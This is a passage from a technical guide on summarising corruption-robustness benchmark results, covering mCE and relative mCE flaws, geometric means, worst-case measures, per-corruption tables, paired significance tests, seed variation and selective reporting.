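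Some benchmarks change the reference model from one dataset to the next. Saxena and colleagues divide by the errors of whichever model had the lowest clean accuracy, which was Gemma-3-12B on MMBench and Molmo2-8B on MMMU-Pro. Qwen3-VL-30B has mCEs of 62.9 on MMBench and 89.0 on MMMU-Pro, but the difference doesn't show that it handles corrupted images better on MMBench, because the two scores are relative to different models. Under this rule, adding a model with lower clean accuracy to the study could change every model's score.

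Like *MoireDB*, *Exploring Corruption Robustness* (2021), a comparison of transformers and other newer architectures, uses an "mCE" with no reference model. It drops AlexNet because the tested networks differ so much from convolutional ones. Its corruption error is the sum of the errors at severities 2 and 5, so a model that is always wrong would score 200%. (The printed formula has a minus sign where the text describes a sum.)

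### Would a geometric mean solve the problem?

Computer engineers had the same argument in the 1980s, when they compared machines by timing a set of programs on each. They often divided a machine's times by those of a reference machine and averaged the ratios. Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, argued that the arithmetic mean of such normalised results is misleading and recommended the geometric mean.

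When error rates are averaged as ratios to a reference model's, the result can depend on which model is the reference. Suppose Model C errs on 20% of images with one corruption and 40% with another, and Model D errs on 40% and 20%. With D as the reference, C scores (0.5 + 2)/2 = 1.25. With C as the reference, D also scores 1.25, so each model appears 25% worse than the other.

The geometric mean multiplies the *n* ratios and takes the *n*th root, which lets the reference model's errors separate out:

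$$G_f=\left(\prod_{c}\frac{\bar e_f(c)}{\bar e_R(c)}\right)^{1/n}=\frac{\left(\prod_{c}\bar e_f(c)\right)^{1/n}}{\left(\prod_{c}\bar e_R(c)\right)^{1/n}}$$

With a geometric mean, every model's score has the same denominator, so the reference can't affect the ranking. Models C and D tie, as they should. The geometric mean of the errors is 34.6% for Model A and 37.9% for Model B, so A ranks above B with any reference.

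But if the two corruptions are equally common, A makes more mistakes than B, 800 to 780 on 1,000 images with each corruption. Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, made this objection to the geometric mean, calling it consistent but "consistently wrong". In his example, processor X takes 20 seconds on one program and 40 on another, while Y takes 10 and 80. The first program makes up 60% of the work. The weighted average times are 28 seconds for X and 38 for Y, so Y is slower. The weighted geometric means are 26.4 and 23.0, which would make Y faster.

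With classification results, the winner under the geometric mean can also depend on whether the researcher averages errors or accuracies. Model A has accuracies of 80% and 40%, and model B has 70% and 52%. The geometric mean accuracy is 56.6% for A and 60.3% for B, so B wins, even though A has the lower geometric mean error. The plain average gives the same ranking either way, because average accuracy is always 100% minus average error. The geometric mean of errors also treats a fall from 2% to 1% as equal to a fall from 80% to 40%, although the second prevents 40 times as many mistakes.

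Smith recommended combining the results first and normalising afterwards. For corruptions with frequencies *p(c)*, that gives

$$\frac{\sum_{c}p(c)\,\bar e_f(c)}{\sum_{c}p(c)\,\bar e_R(c)}$$

This ratio always ranks models by their expected number of mistakes. With equal frequencies, A and B score 0.667 and 0.650 against the first reference, and 0.571 and 0.557 against the second, so B ranks first in both cases. The CE already follows Smith's rule across severity levels, since it sums the errors before dividing, but the mCE does not follow it across corruptions. For ResNet-50 with AlexNet as the reference, applying the rule to both gives about 77, close to the published 76.7.

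Smith's argument is stronger for computers than for corruptions, because the time a machine needs to run a known set of programs can be measured, while nobody knows how often each corruption occurs in photographs in general. Equal frequencies are also an assumption, but they are easier to understand than weights derived from AlexNet and easier to replace for a particular camera.

### What the relative mCE adds, and where it fails

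A model can score better than AlexNet on mCE but worse on relative mCE, because relative mCE subtracts the clean error. This happens with ResNet-50 and more clearly with VGG-19, a convolutional network from 2014, which has an mCE of 88.9 and a relative mCE of 122.9.

Subtracting the clean error makes the denominators smaller and the weights more uneven. AlexNet's error rises by about 49 points on impulse noise, 17 on JPEG compression and 13 on brightness. A point of error on brightness therefore counts 3.8 times as much as a point on impulse noise in the relative mCE, compared with 1.6 times in the mCE. SqueezeNet, a very small network, has a CE of 134 on JPEG compression but a relative CE of 229. JPEG compression alone accounts for nearly half of the 17.9 points by which SqueezeNet's relative mCE exceeds AlexNet's (calculated from the 2019 results).

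A more robust reference would make this worse. If the reference's error rose by only 1 point on brightness and the tested model's by 5, the relative CE would be 500, which would add 33 points to the average over 15 corruptions. If the reference's error instead fell by 1 point, the same model would score −500, which would look like an outstanding result.

A model's relative mCE can also improve when the model gets worse at clean images. Suppose training changes a model's clean error from 20% to 30% and its corrupted error from 50% to 52%. The model is worse on both, but its relative score improves because the rise in error has shrunk from 30 points to 22. In the extreme case, a program that gives the same answer for every ImageNet picture is wrong 99.9% of the time, with or without corruption. Its relative mCE is 0, the score of a model unaffected by corruption, while its mCE is 129.

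Other papers use similar names for different ratios. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks to Common Corruptions* (2022), which tests models on microscope images of tissue, defines relative corruption error as the average error on corrupted images divided by the error on clean images. On the 2019 ImageNet-C results, that ratio would be about 2.6 for ResNet-50 and 1.8 for AlexNet, so AlexNet would look much more robust.

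Saxena and colleagues divide by something else again. In their benchmark of vision-language models, the visual gain *VG* is a model's accuracy with clean pictures minus its accuracy with no pictures. The relative corruption error is the accuracy lost to a corruption as a percentage of that gain:

$$RCE=\frac{\Delta}{VG}\times100\%$$

A score of 100% means the corrupted picture is no more useful than no picture. The scale is informative when the visual gain is large, as on MMBench, where the gain averages 46.7 points. On MMMU-Pro the gain averages only 11.9 points, and for Qwen3-VL-4B it is 7.1, so each point of lost accuracy adds 14 points to that model's score.

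Averaged over all 133 settings, Qwen3-VL-4B has a relative corruption error of −6.8% on MMMU-Pro. The model loses 7.1 points without pictures, so −6.8% is an average improvement of about half a point, or two to three of the 532 questions. Saxena and colleagues take this as confirmation that the model barely relies on the pictures, but all 133 losses are measured from the same clean score, which has a standard error of about 2 points. If that score was slightly low by chance, every corruption would look less harmful. The model exceeds 100% in two settings, which the paper calls "truly adversarial". Its largest loss is 7.4 points, so it got only one or two fewer questions right with corrupted pictures than with none.

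Reporting the rise in error in percentage points avoids these unstable divisions. This measure still favors models with high clean error, so it should appear beside the clean error.

### Measuring the worst cases

An average can look good while a model fails badly in a few conditions. Saxena and colleagues therefore report three further measures, each using the accuracy loss Δ in a setting:

- **Worst-case drop:** the largest Δ over all 133 settings.
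- **Severe-failure rate:** the share of the 133 settings in which Δ is more than a tenth of the model's clean accuracy.
- **Worst drop at low severity:** the largest Δ over the 42 graded corruptions at their mildest level.

The table gives these for MMBench, along with clean accuracy and two averages. The mean loss is a percentage of the visual gain, while the two worst drops are in percentage points.

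| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE | Mean loss (% of visual gain) | Worst-case drop | Severe-failure rate (%) | Worst drop at low severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 88.4 | 77.5 | 3.9 | 26.3 | 3.8 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 90.2 | 70.8 | 5.2 | 30.2 | 5.3 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 90.7 | 62.9 | 3.5 | 29.4 | 3.8 | 6.1 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 86.3 | 98.3 | 7.7 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.8 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 89.1 | 81.2 | 6.5 | 31.7 | 8.3 | 9.6 |
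| InternVL3.5-14B | 86.6 | 92.0 | 6.0 | 29.4 | 9.0 | 9.5 |
| Molmo2-4B | 88.5 | 79.2 | 5.5 | 33.1 | 4.5 | 7.4 |
| Molmo2-8B | 88.4 | 78.2 | 4.4 | 33.9 | 4.5 | 6.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 85.3 | 100.0 | 6.4 | 32.1 | 8.3 | 10.7 |

Molmo2-8B loses an average of 4.4% of its visual gain (about 2.1 points of accuracy), compared with 7.7% (about 3.5 points) for InternVL3.5-4B. Yet Molmo2-8B has the largest worst-case drop of all nine models, 33.9 points against 30.5 for InternVL3.5-4B. It does better than InternVL3.5-4B on the other two measures, with severe failures in 6 of the 133 settings rather than 13, and a worst drop at low severity of 6.3 points rather than 10.8. On these numbers, someone who expects mostly mild corruption would choose Molmo2-8B, but anyone whose software might enlarge pictures heavily would have to look at that setting separately, because it is among the most damaging in the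 benchmark.

The two averages can also rank models differently. InternVL3.5-14B has a higher mCE than the 8B version but a smaller mean loss, largely because it makes more mistakes on clean pictures. The mCE and the mean loss weight the conditions differently, too. The mCE weights each of the 49 corruptions equally, so a vertical flip, which has no severity levels, has a weight of 1/49. The mean loss weights all 133 settings equally, so the same flip has a weight of 1/133.

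The severe-failure rate depends on its threshold, which rises with clean accuracy. For Molmo2-8B on MMBench, a drop counts as severe above 8.8 points. For Gemma-3-12B on MMMU-Pro, where clean accuracy is 33.0%, the threshold is 3.3 points, or about 18 questions. Gemma's severe-failure rate on MMMU-Pro is 27.1%, although its worst drop is only 9.9 points. The rate is also a share of the benchmark's settings, so it can differ from the chance of a severe failure in use, which depends on how often each setting occurs.

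### The trouble with a maximum

A worst-case drop depends on a single setting, so it is noisier than an average over 133 settings. Each MMBench score comes from 869 questions, and the standard error of the worst drop is at least 1.6 points for both Molmo2-8B and InternVL3.5-4B. The two drops differ by 3.4 points, with a standard error of at least 2.2 if they are treated as independent. The models answered the same questions, so a paired test might be more decisive, but the published totals aren't enough to run one. The reversal between the two models could therefore be due to chance.

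Picking the largest of many noisy results also makes the worst case look worse than it is. Suppose all 42 corruptions at low severity truly lower a model's score by 2 points, and each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The largest measured drop would then average about 4.2 points. This bias is small when one setting is far worse than the rest, as with strong upsampling, but it matters when many settings are almost equally harmful. A researcher can avoid this bias by finding the worst setting on half of the images and measuring the drop on the other half.

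A model's worst-case drop depends on which corruptions the benchmark includes, however large the sample. Adding a corruption can raise the worst-case drop or leave it unchanged, but never lower it, so a maximum over 49 corruptions isn't comparable with one over 15. The drop depends just as much on the preset used for each corruption. With a milder upsampling preset, the InternVL models' worst-case drop would probably have been several points smaller.

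Which corruption is worst can depend on the score used, as it does for ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C. A worst-case result therefore needs the name of the corruption and the score used to choose it.

Averaging over severity levels before taking the maximum makes it steadier. Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026) do this in *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, for models that predict quantities such as air pollution from sensor readings. They test eight kinds of fault, average the results for each over a range of strengths, and report the worst of the eight averages. They list the model's relative degradation, its error on clean data and its error under the worst fault separately, because a model can degrade little and still be inaccurate. For images, the equivalent would be the highest of the 15 corruptions' mean errors, which uses five times as many predictions as the worst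 of the 75 cells but can hide a failure that occurs at only one severity level.

### Matching the summary to the question

Each summary suits a particular question and needs some other information beside it.

| Question | Summary | Report with it |
|---|---|---|
| How many mistakes does the model make if the tested corruptions are equally common? | Plain average error | The list of corruptions and severity levels |
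| How many will it make in one particular use? | Average error weighted by estimated frequency | The frequencies and their source |
| How does it compare with earlier ImageNet-C results? | mCE with AlexNet as the reference | The 15 AlexNet errors, and whether the test used the stored files |
| How much accuracy does corruption cost it? | Average rise in error, in points | Clean error |
| How bad can a single tested condition be? | Worst-case drop | The name of the condition, the number of conditions and the standard error |
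| In how many tested conditions does it fail badly? | Severe-failure rate | The threshold in points |
| Can a mild corruption already do serious harm? | Worst drop at the lowest severity | The preset for that level |

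## Building and reading a per-corruption table

Every summary score for ImageNet-C is calculated from the same 75 error rates. Readers who have the rates can calculate any average or worst case, but they can't recover the rates from an mCE. A paper should therefore publish all the rates in a file and include a shorter table in the text for readers who don't open the file.

### From the file to the printed table

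It is easiest to start with the file, because a script can then generate the printed table from it. Each row gives one model's result in one cell. The clean images also get a row, labelled here as severity 0. The numbers are invented.

| Model | Training run | Corruption | Severity | Images | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 1 | none | 0 | 50,000 | 11,950 |
| New | 1 | none | 0 | 50,000 | 12,100 |
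| Comparison | 1 | fog | 3 | 50,000 | 24,310 |
| New | 1 | fog | 3 | 50,000 | 23,105 |

In this example, the error on severity 3 fog falls from 48.6% to 46.2%, while the clean error rises from 23.9% to 24.2%. Counts are more useful than rounded percentages because a reader can calculate a margin of error from them. With one training run of each of two models, the whole file has 152 rows.

*Reliable Virtual Sensing* (Brandt, Puetz and colleagues, 2026) benchmarks models that estimate a hard-to-measure quantity, such as the temperature of a tyre, from the readings of other sensors. Its software saves one row for every combination of model, dataset, type of sensor failure, affected sensor and severity. Each row includes the error under that failure, the error on clean data, the error of a trivial baseline and a confidence interval.

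If possible, researchers should also save the model's prediction for every image. On ImageNet-C that means 3.75 million predictions per model, which take up only 7.5 megabytes at two bytes each.

The printed table can average over the five severity levels and have one row per corruption. It needs the comparison model's error $\bar e_{comp}(c)$, the new model's error $\bar e_{new}(c)$, and the difference between them in percentage points:

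$$d(c)=\bar e_{new}(c)-\bar e_{comp}(c)$$

A negative difference in error is an improvement. The sign is reversed in a table of accuracies, so the caption should specify whether the table contains errors or accuracies. Clean error goes in the first row.

Raw errors are better than CEs for this purpose, because a point of CE stands for a different number of mistakes on each corruption. CEs can go in an extra column if they are needed for comparison with earlier work.

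A mean for each family of corruptions makes a long table easier to read, but it should appear below the individual results instead of replacing them. The mean of the four family means differs slightly from the mean over all 15 corruptions, because the noise family has three corruptions and the others have four each.

### What RobustBench provides

RobustBench is a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers. In August 2025, its CIFAR-10-C ranking listed 23 models, each with its accuracy on clean images and a single average accuracy on corrupted ones. The ranking had no columns for individual corruptions.

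One of the models is a network trained with Gaussian noise on half of the images in each batch. Its corrupted accuracy is 85.04%, compared with 73.46% for an ordinary network. A note warns that Gaussian noise is one of the test corruptions, but the leaderboard doesn't show how much of the 11.6-point difference comes from noise. (The two networks also have different architectures.)

Many of the models in RobustBench can be downloaded, so readers can measure their per-corruption accuracy themselves. In the *RobustBench* documentation, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues include a short program that prints a model's accuracy for each combination of corruption and severity level in ImageNet-3DCC, using 5,000 images for each combination.

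An average over corruptions can hide poor accuracy on one of them. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with severity 5 fog, an ordinary network was 74.4% accurate, while three adversarially trained networks scored 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. Yet Croce and colleagues note that adversarial training helps on average over CIFAR-10-C, and the ordinary network ranks last on the leaderboard, below several adversarially trained ones. Someone choosing a model for foggy roads by rank alone could easily pick one that is much less accurate in fog.

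A table's caption should describe how the researchers prepared the images, because preparation can affect how models rank. Until May 2022, RobustBench resized and cropped the ImageNet-C images before testing, although they were already the right size. Correcting this swapped the top two models.

### What the table reveals about noise training

Ford and colleagues had found that training on Gaussian noise helps with noise but hurts on fog and contrast. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) investigated why in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* and published accuracies for each corruption. One experiment compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with one trained on images with Gaussian noise of varying strength. They applied the corruptions in memory and left out motion blur, snow and frost because they couldn't run them for software reasons.

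The table below shows their results in the layout described above. Each error is 100% minus the published accuracy, and the means and changes are calculated before rounding.

| Corruption | Ordinary training: error (%) | Noise training: error (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 23.8 | 25.8 | +2.0 |
| Gaussian noise | 55.1 | 30.4 | −24.6 |
| Shot noise | 57.1 | 31.8 | −25.3 |
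| Impulse noise | 57.9 | 32.2 | −25.8 |
| *Mean of noise* | 56.7 | 31.5 | −25.2 |
| Defocus blur | 49.8 | 47.1 | −2.7 |
| Glass blur | 58.1 | 47.8 | −10.3 |
| Zoom blur | 63.4 | 63.5 | +0.1 |
| *Mean of blur (3 of 4)* | 57.1 | 52.8 | −4.3 |
| Fog | 42.9 | 52.6 | +9.8 |
| Brightness | 30.3 | 33.1 | +2.9 |
| *Mean of weather (2 of 4)* | 36.6 | 42.9 | +6.3 |
| Contrast | 55.5 | 64.2 | +8.7 |
| Elastic transformation | 43.6 | 40.0 | −3.6 |
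| Pixelation | 41.7 | 38.3 | −3.5 |
| JPEG compression | 33.7 | 30.0 | −3.7 |
| *Mean of digital* | 43.6 | 43.1 | −0.5 |
| **Mean of all 12** | 49.1 | 42.6 | −6.5 |

A paper that reported only the last row could claim a gain of 6.5 points. But the three noise corruptions account for 97% of that gain, and the average error on the other nine falls by only about 0.3 points. The family means can also mislead. The digital mean hardly changes, because a large loss on contrast offsets smaller gains on the other three digital corruptions.

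Yin and colleagues also tested AutoAugment without its brightness and contrast operations. Its average error was 41.2%, only 1.3 points lower than with noise training, but the gains were spread much more evenly across corruptions. AutoAugment lowered the error on 11 of the 12 corruptions, including fog by 8.2 points and contrast by 12.1, and raised it on zoom blur by 2.7.

The per-corruption results can also explain why two summary scores move in opposite directions. In the same study, adversarial training lowered the average error on CIFAR-10-C from 22.7% to 19.1% but raised the mCE from 100 to 108. Yin and colleagues used the ordinary network as the reference for the mCE, and it makes few mistakes on fog and brightness. Adversarial training raised the error on fog from 10.0% to 27.4%, a CE of 273, and the error on brightness from 5.1% to 13.0%, a CE of 255. These two ratios outweighed large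 improvements on noise and glass blur.

### The frequency account

Yin and colleagues explain the trade-off by treating an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency (coarse) waves make up the gradual changes in brightness across the image, and high-frequency (fine) waves make up its edges and textures. Natural images are mostly low-frequency. Gaussian noise is spread evenly over all frequencies, so high frequencies make up a much larger share of it than of the image underneath. Fog and contrast corruptions mainly change the low frequencies.

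To measure this for a corruption *c*, they take the change it makes to an image, *c(x)* − *x*, and calculate how much of the energy of that change is at high frequencies:

$$\frac{\lVert H(c(x)-x)\rVert^2}{\lVert c(x)-x\rVert^2}$$

Here *H* is a filter that keeps only the finest waves. The fraction is close to 1 for a corruption that alters only fine detail and close to 0 for one that alters only broad areas. On CIFAR-10-C, training with noise tended to improve accuracy on corruptions with a high fraction and reduce it on those with a low fraction.

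According to this account, noise training teaches a network to ignore fine detail and depend more on coarse patterns, so its accuracy drops when fog or a change in contrast disturbs those patterns. Two experiments support this. In one, Yin and colleagues added a single wave at a time to the test images. The noise-trained network was much more accurate than the ordinary one on images with fine waves, but slightly less accurate on those with the coarsest waves.

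In the other experiment, they put a filter in front of a ResNet-50. When the filter removed fine detail, the error on glass blur fell from 58.1% to 40.0%, but the error on fog rose from 42.9% to 59.7%. A filter that removed coarse patterns lowered the error on fog to 35.4% but raised the error on Gaussian noise from 55.1% to 60.2%.

Frequency is not the whole explanation, because training on low-frequency noise can make a network worse on fog. Yin and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on "fog noise", random noise with the same average strength as fog at each frequency. This raised the error on real fog at all five severity levels, from 3.9% to 9.1% at severity 1 and from 25.7% to 53.7% at severity 5. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore fine detail with little loss, but not coarse patterns, because those contain most of the information in a natural image. *Improving robustness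 against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) also describes robustness to fog, haze and contrast as harder to achieve than robustness to noise and blur.

Ford and colleagues found a much weaker trade-off on the stored ImageNet-C files, and the same may be true here, so the caption of the table above would need the words "applied in memory".

### When the best model changes from row to row

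With more than two models, a per-corruption table can show that the overall winner isn't the best choice for every condition. The benchmark of Brandt and colleagues is an example, although it uses sensor readings instead of images. They tested nine models on nine datasets with ten types of sensor failure. For each type, they divided the average error under failure by the error on clean data, so a ratio of 1 means no deterioration.

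The next table shows four of the models and four of the failures. XGBoost is an ensemble of decision trees, and the other three are versions of the same transformer. One was trained with whole sensors randomly switched off, one was trained on adversarial examples, and one was pretrained to reconstruct readings from faulty sensors.

| Failure | XGBoost | Sensor dropout | Adversarial training | Fault pre-training |
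|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimming (soft limit on extreme readings) | 1.047 | **1.017** | 1.041 | 1.070 |
| Scaling (readings multiplied by a constant) | 1.216 | 1.484 | **1.215** | 1.405 |
| Noise | **1.255** | 1.890 | 1.348 | 1.534 |
| Hard fault (sensor stuck at one value) | 1.634 | 1.725 | 1.509 | **1.456** |

The figures in bold are the lowest among all nine models, and a different model is best in each row. The transformer trained with sensor dropout is the best of the nine on trimming but only eighth on noise. Over all ten failures, no model is best more than four times. An overall score would hide most of this. For example, XGBoost, adversarial training and fault pre-training have similar overall ratios (1.281, 1.253 and 1.272) but quite different weaknesses.

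Which model ranks best also depends on whether the table contains errors or ratios. ModernTCN, a convolutional network, has the lowest error of the nine under trimming but the highest ratio. Its clean error is so low that it stays ahead even after the largest relative deterioration. A table with only one measure would make it look either excellent or fragile, which is another reason to print clean error beside the corrupted errors.

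### Answers lost and answers gained

Even the result for a single corruption can combine two opposite effects. If a model's accuracy falls from 52% to 45%, corruption may have changed 7% of its answers from right to wrong and none from wrong to right, or 12% from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) counted both kinds of change in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*. They gave 13 models 849 multiple-choice questions about pictures, first with the clean picture and then with 19 corruptions at five severity levels. The table shows percentages of all pairs of clean and corrupted answers.

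| | Right on the corrupted picture | Wrong on the corrupted picture |
|---|---|---|
| **Right on the clean picture** | 39.91 | 12.04 |
| **Wrong on the clean picture** | 4.82 | 43.23 |

Corruption changes 12.04% of the answers from right to wrong and 4.82% from wrong to right. Accuracy therefore falls by only 7.2 points, although almost 17% of the answers switch between right and wrong. The models lose 23% of the answers they originally had right, and for a user who relies on those answers, this figure is a better measure of the damage than the 7.2-point drop.

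A model that is unsure on a multiple-choice question may switch to the right option by luck, so not every gained answer is evidence that corruption helps. Sui and colleagues found that originally wrong answers improved more as corruption became stronger, which they interpret as instability. Part of this pattern follows from grouping answers by whether they were originally right, since an answer that starts out wrong can only stay wrong or become right.

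These rates are also higher than they would be on ordinary questions, because Sui and colleagues started with 4,000 questions and kept only those on which corruption made three small models change their answers.

A per-corruption table can include two extra columns, "lost" for the share of images classified correctly only when clean, and "gained" for the share classified correctly only when corrupted. The fall in accuracy is lost minus gained. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also separates wrong answers that stay the same from those that change to a different wrong answer. Neither kind affects accuracy, but a change from one wrong label to another shows that the corruption affected the prediction.

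Wei and colleagues also used saved predictions to identify in advance which images a model would get wrong in two existing datasets of photographs, one of images shown on a screen and one of images printed on paper. For each image that the model recognised when clean, they averaged the probability it gave to the correct class under artificial corruptions, which cannot be calculated from a file with only the error rate in each cell. Across 44 models, the fifth of the images with the lowest averages accounted for 67% of the failures in mildly degraded photographs of screens and 45% of those in photographs of prints. Choosing images by the model's confidence on the clean version found 58% and 36%.

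### Sampling error and paired comparison

Each error rate in the table is an estimate from a limited number of test images. If a model has accuracy *a* on *n* images, the 95% margin for sampling error is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

The margin is largest near 50% accuracy, where it is about 0.44 percentage points with 50,000 images, 1.4 with 5,000 and 3.1 with 1,000. On the 869 MMBench questions that Saxena and colleagues used, an accuracy of 88.4% has a margin of about 2.1 points. Printing such a result to two decimal places suggests far more precision than it has.

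The average over the 75 cells of ImageNet-C has a larger margin of error than 3.75 million independent predictions would give. The predictions come from only 50,000 photographs, and a photograph that is hard to recognise in one cell is often hard in others. To get the right margin, a researcher can average each photograph's results over all 75 cells and then calculate how much these averages vary between photographs.

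Comparing two models by their separate margins is usually too cautious. Both models take the same test, so an unusually difficult set of images lowers the accuracy of both and has less effect on the difference between them. A paired comparison uses only the images on which exactly one of the models is right. Let *b* be the share that only the new model gets right and *c* the share that only the comparison model gets right. The gain in accuracy is *b* − *c*, with a standard error of

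$$\sqrt{\frac{b+c-(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose, as an invented example, that two models see 5,000 images from one cell:

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Comparison model right** | 2,250 | 250 |
| **Comparison model wrong** | 300 | 2,200 |

Suppose the comparison model is 50% accurate and the new model 51%. If each had been tested on a separate set of 5,000 images, the 1-point gain would have a margin of about 2.0 points and could easily be due to chance. With paired results, where *b* is 6% and *c* is 5%, the margin is 0.9 points and the gain is probably real. McNemar's test (1947), a standard test for paired data, uses the same two quantities as counts, here 300 and 250 images, and gives a *p*-value of about 0.03.

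Pairing helps more when two models make the same mistakes more often, so it is especially useful for comparing a model with a slightly modified version of it. A reader can't do this calculation from the two accuracies alone, so authors have to publish either the predictions for each image or the counts *b* and *c* for each cell. Because a full table contains 75 comparisons, a few will probably pass a 95% test by chance.

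### Variation between training runs

Neither calculation accounts for how the results might differ if the researchers trained the models again. Training starts from random weights and takes the images in a random order. Both depend on a number called the seed, so two runs of the same program with different seeds produce different networks.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour and colleagues measured how much accuracy on ImageNet-C varies between training runs. They trained 50 ResNet-50 models that differed only in their seeds. They also fine-tuned one BiT model, a larger convolutional network pretrained on another image collection, 30 times with different seeds and ways of setting the initial weights. The table shows the mean accuracy in per cent for four corruptions at severity 5, with the standard deviation between runs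 in brackets.

| Test images | ResNet-50 (50 runs) | BiT (30 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelation | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |

On clean images the copies of ResNet-50 are almost indistinguishable, but on pixelation they vary more than 20 times as much. If *s* is the standard deviation between runs and a researcher trains each of two methods *k* times, the difference between their averages has a standard error of

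$$s\sqrt{\frac{2}{k}}$$

With a run-to-run standard deviation of *s* = 2.4 points and one run of each method, the difference between the two methods has a standard deviation of 3.4 points. Two equally good methods would differ by at most 6.7 points on severity 5 pixelation in 95% of such comparisons. With five runs of each, the 95% margin for the difference between their means falls to about 3.5 points, including the uncertainty from estimating *s* from those ten runs.

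The problem remains for BiT even though its runs start from the same pre-trained weights. The corruption under which accuracy varies most can also change with the model, from pixelation for ResNet-50 to contrast for BiT. Choosing the run with the best clean accuracy wouldn't help much either, because D'Amour and colleagues found only weak correlations between clean and corrupted accuracy within each group of runs.

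Correlations between different corruptions were also weak. A run that was unusually good on pixelation wasn't reliably good on contrast, so some of the variation should cancel out in an average over all 15 corruptions. The mCE is therefore probably steadier than a single cell, but these results don't show by how much. They cover only four corruptions at the highest severity, and the networks date from 2020, so a researcher with a newer model or training recipe should measure the variation again.

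Researchers still publish results from single training runs. Brandt and colleagues, for example, trained each model once per dataset, always with seed 42. Their confidence intervals come from resampling the test data 200 times, so they cover sampling error but not the variation between training runs. Large differences in their table, such as 1.255 against 1.890 on noise, may well remain after retraining. But the difference between 1.215 and 1.216 on scaling is too small to show that either model is better.

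How many runs a paper needs depends on its claim. If the paper only recommends one downloadable checkpoint, a paired comparison on the test images is enough, because users will get exactly those weights. A claim that a training method improves robustness needs several runs of both the method and the comparison model, because it covers networks that other people will train. The printed table can then show the mean difference for each corruption with the standard deviation between runs beside it, while the file keeps a separate row for every run.

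## How selective reporting produces a gain, and how to detect it

Selective reporting means choosing which results to show, deliberately or not, after seeing which ones favour the method. It can produce a misleading gain even if every printed number is correct. For example, the noise-trained ResNet-50 in the last section lowered the average error by 25 points on the three noise corruptions but by only 0.3 points on the other nine, so a paper that printed only the first figure would mislead its readers.

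### Kinds of selection

In deliberate selection, a researcher runs all 15 corruptions, sees the method fail on fog and contrast, and leaves those two out to hide the failure.

Researchers can also select results without intending to. A researcher sees poor results on fog, notices that the artificial fog looks unrealistic, and drops it for that reason. The objection may be sound, but the researcher probably wouldn't have looked for one if the results had been good.

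When authors declare a restriction, such as the short list of corruptions for a ship's camera, they explain it and limit their claims to the corruptions they tested.

Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021) draw a similar distinction in *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*. They accept changing the performance measure after seeing the results if researchers justify and document the change, but find it questionable when it serves the researchers' hopes. They believe that very few researchers intend to cheat and that the bias is often subconscious. Deliberate and unplanned selection distort a reported gain in the same way, so a reader can question the gain without accusing anyone of cheating.

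Declaring a restriction doesn't show when the researchers decided on it. *SwordBench*, for instance, states that it excludes severity 5, but a reader can't tell from that statement whether the decision came before the results. Nießl and colleagues make the same point about benchmark studies in general. The timing matters because a subset chosen at random beforehand makes the estimated gain less precise but doesn't bias it.

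### Counting the available comparisons

Suppose a researcher can choose from the following options:

- five groupings of corruptions (all 15, or any one of the four families);
- three sets of severity levels (all five, severity 5 alone, or severities 1 to 4);
- three metrics (average error, mCE or relative mCE);
- four backbones.

That makes 5 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 180 possible comparisons between the new method and the comparison model. If the two were equally good, about half would favour the new method by chance.

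The researcher could then report the largest gain. If the 180 measured differences were independent, with a standard deviation of 1 point, the largest would average about 2.7 points. They overlap heavily, since many of them reuse the same error rates. But even if they behaved like 16 independent comparisons (four families on four backbones), the largest would average about 1.8 points. A researcher who could pick any set of corruptions, not just a whole family, would have 32,767 choices.

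Nießl and colleagues studied this kind of freedom using a published comparison of 13 methods for predicting patient survival on 18 datasets. They varied the datasets, the performance measure, the treatment of failed runs and the way of combining results to show how much the ranking of the methods depends on these choices. They conclude that this freedom, combined with selective reporting, leads to over-optimistic claims.

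### A reversal in the 2019 results

Reporting only a subset of corruptions can easily reverse a ranking, as two ordinary networks from the 2019 results of Hendrycks and Dietterich show. VGG-19 with batch normalization has an mCE of 81.6, about 3 points better than ResNet-18's 84.7, and a lower CE on 12 of the 15 corruptions. It leads by 9 points on fog, 8 on brightness, 6 each on snow and frost, 5 each on Gaussian and shot noise, 4 on contrast, 3 each on impulse noise, motion blur and zoom blur, and 2 each on defocus blur and JPEG compression. ResNet-18 leads by 3 points on glass blur, 4 on elastic transformation and 5 on pixelation.

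The table gives the mean CE for several subsets, calculated from the published values, which are rounded to whole numbers.

| Corruptions in the average | VGG-19 with batch normalization | ResNet-18 | Better network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 84.3 | 88.7 | VGG-19 |
| Blur | 86.5 | 87.8 | VGG-19 |
| Weather | 72.0 | 79.3 | VGG-19 |
| Digital | 84.0 | 83.3 | ResNet-18 |
| Digital, with brightness added | 79.4 | 80.4 | VGG-19 |
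| Glass blur, elastic transformation, pixelation | 91.0 | 87.0 | ResNet-18 |
| The same three, defocus blur and JPEG compression | 87.6 | 86.0 | ResNet-18 |

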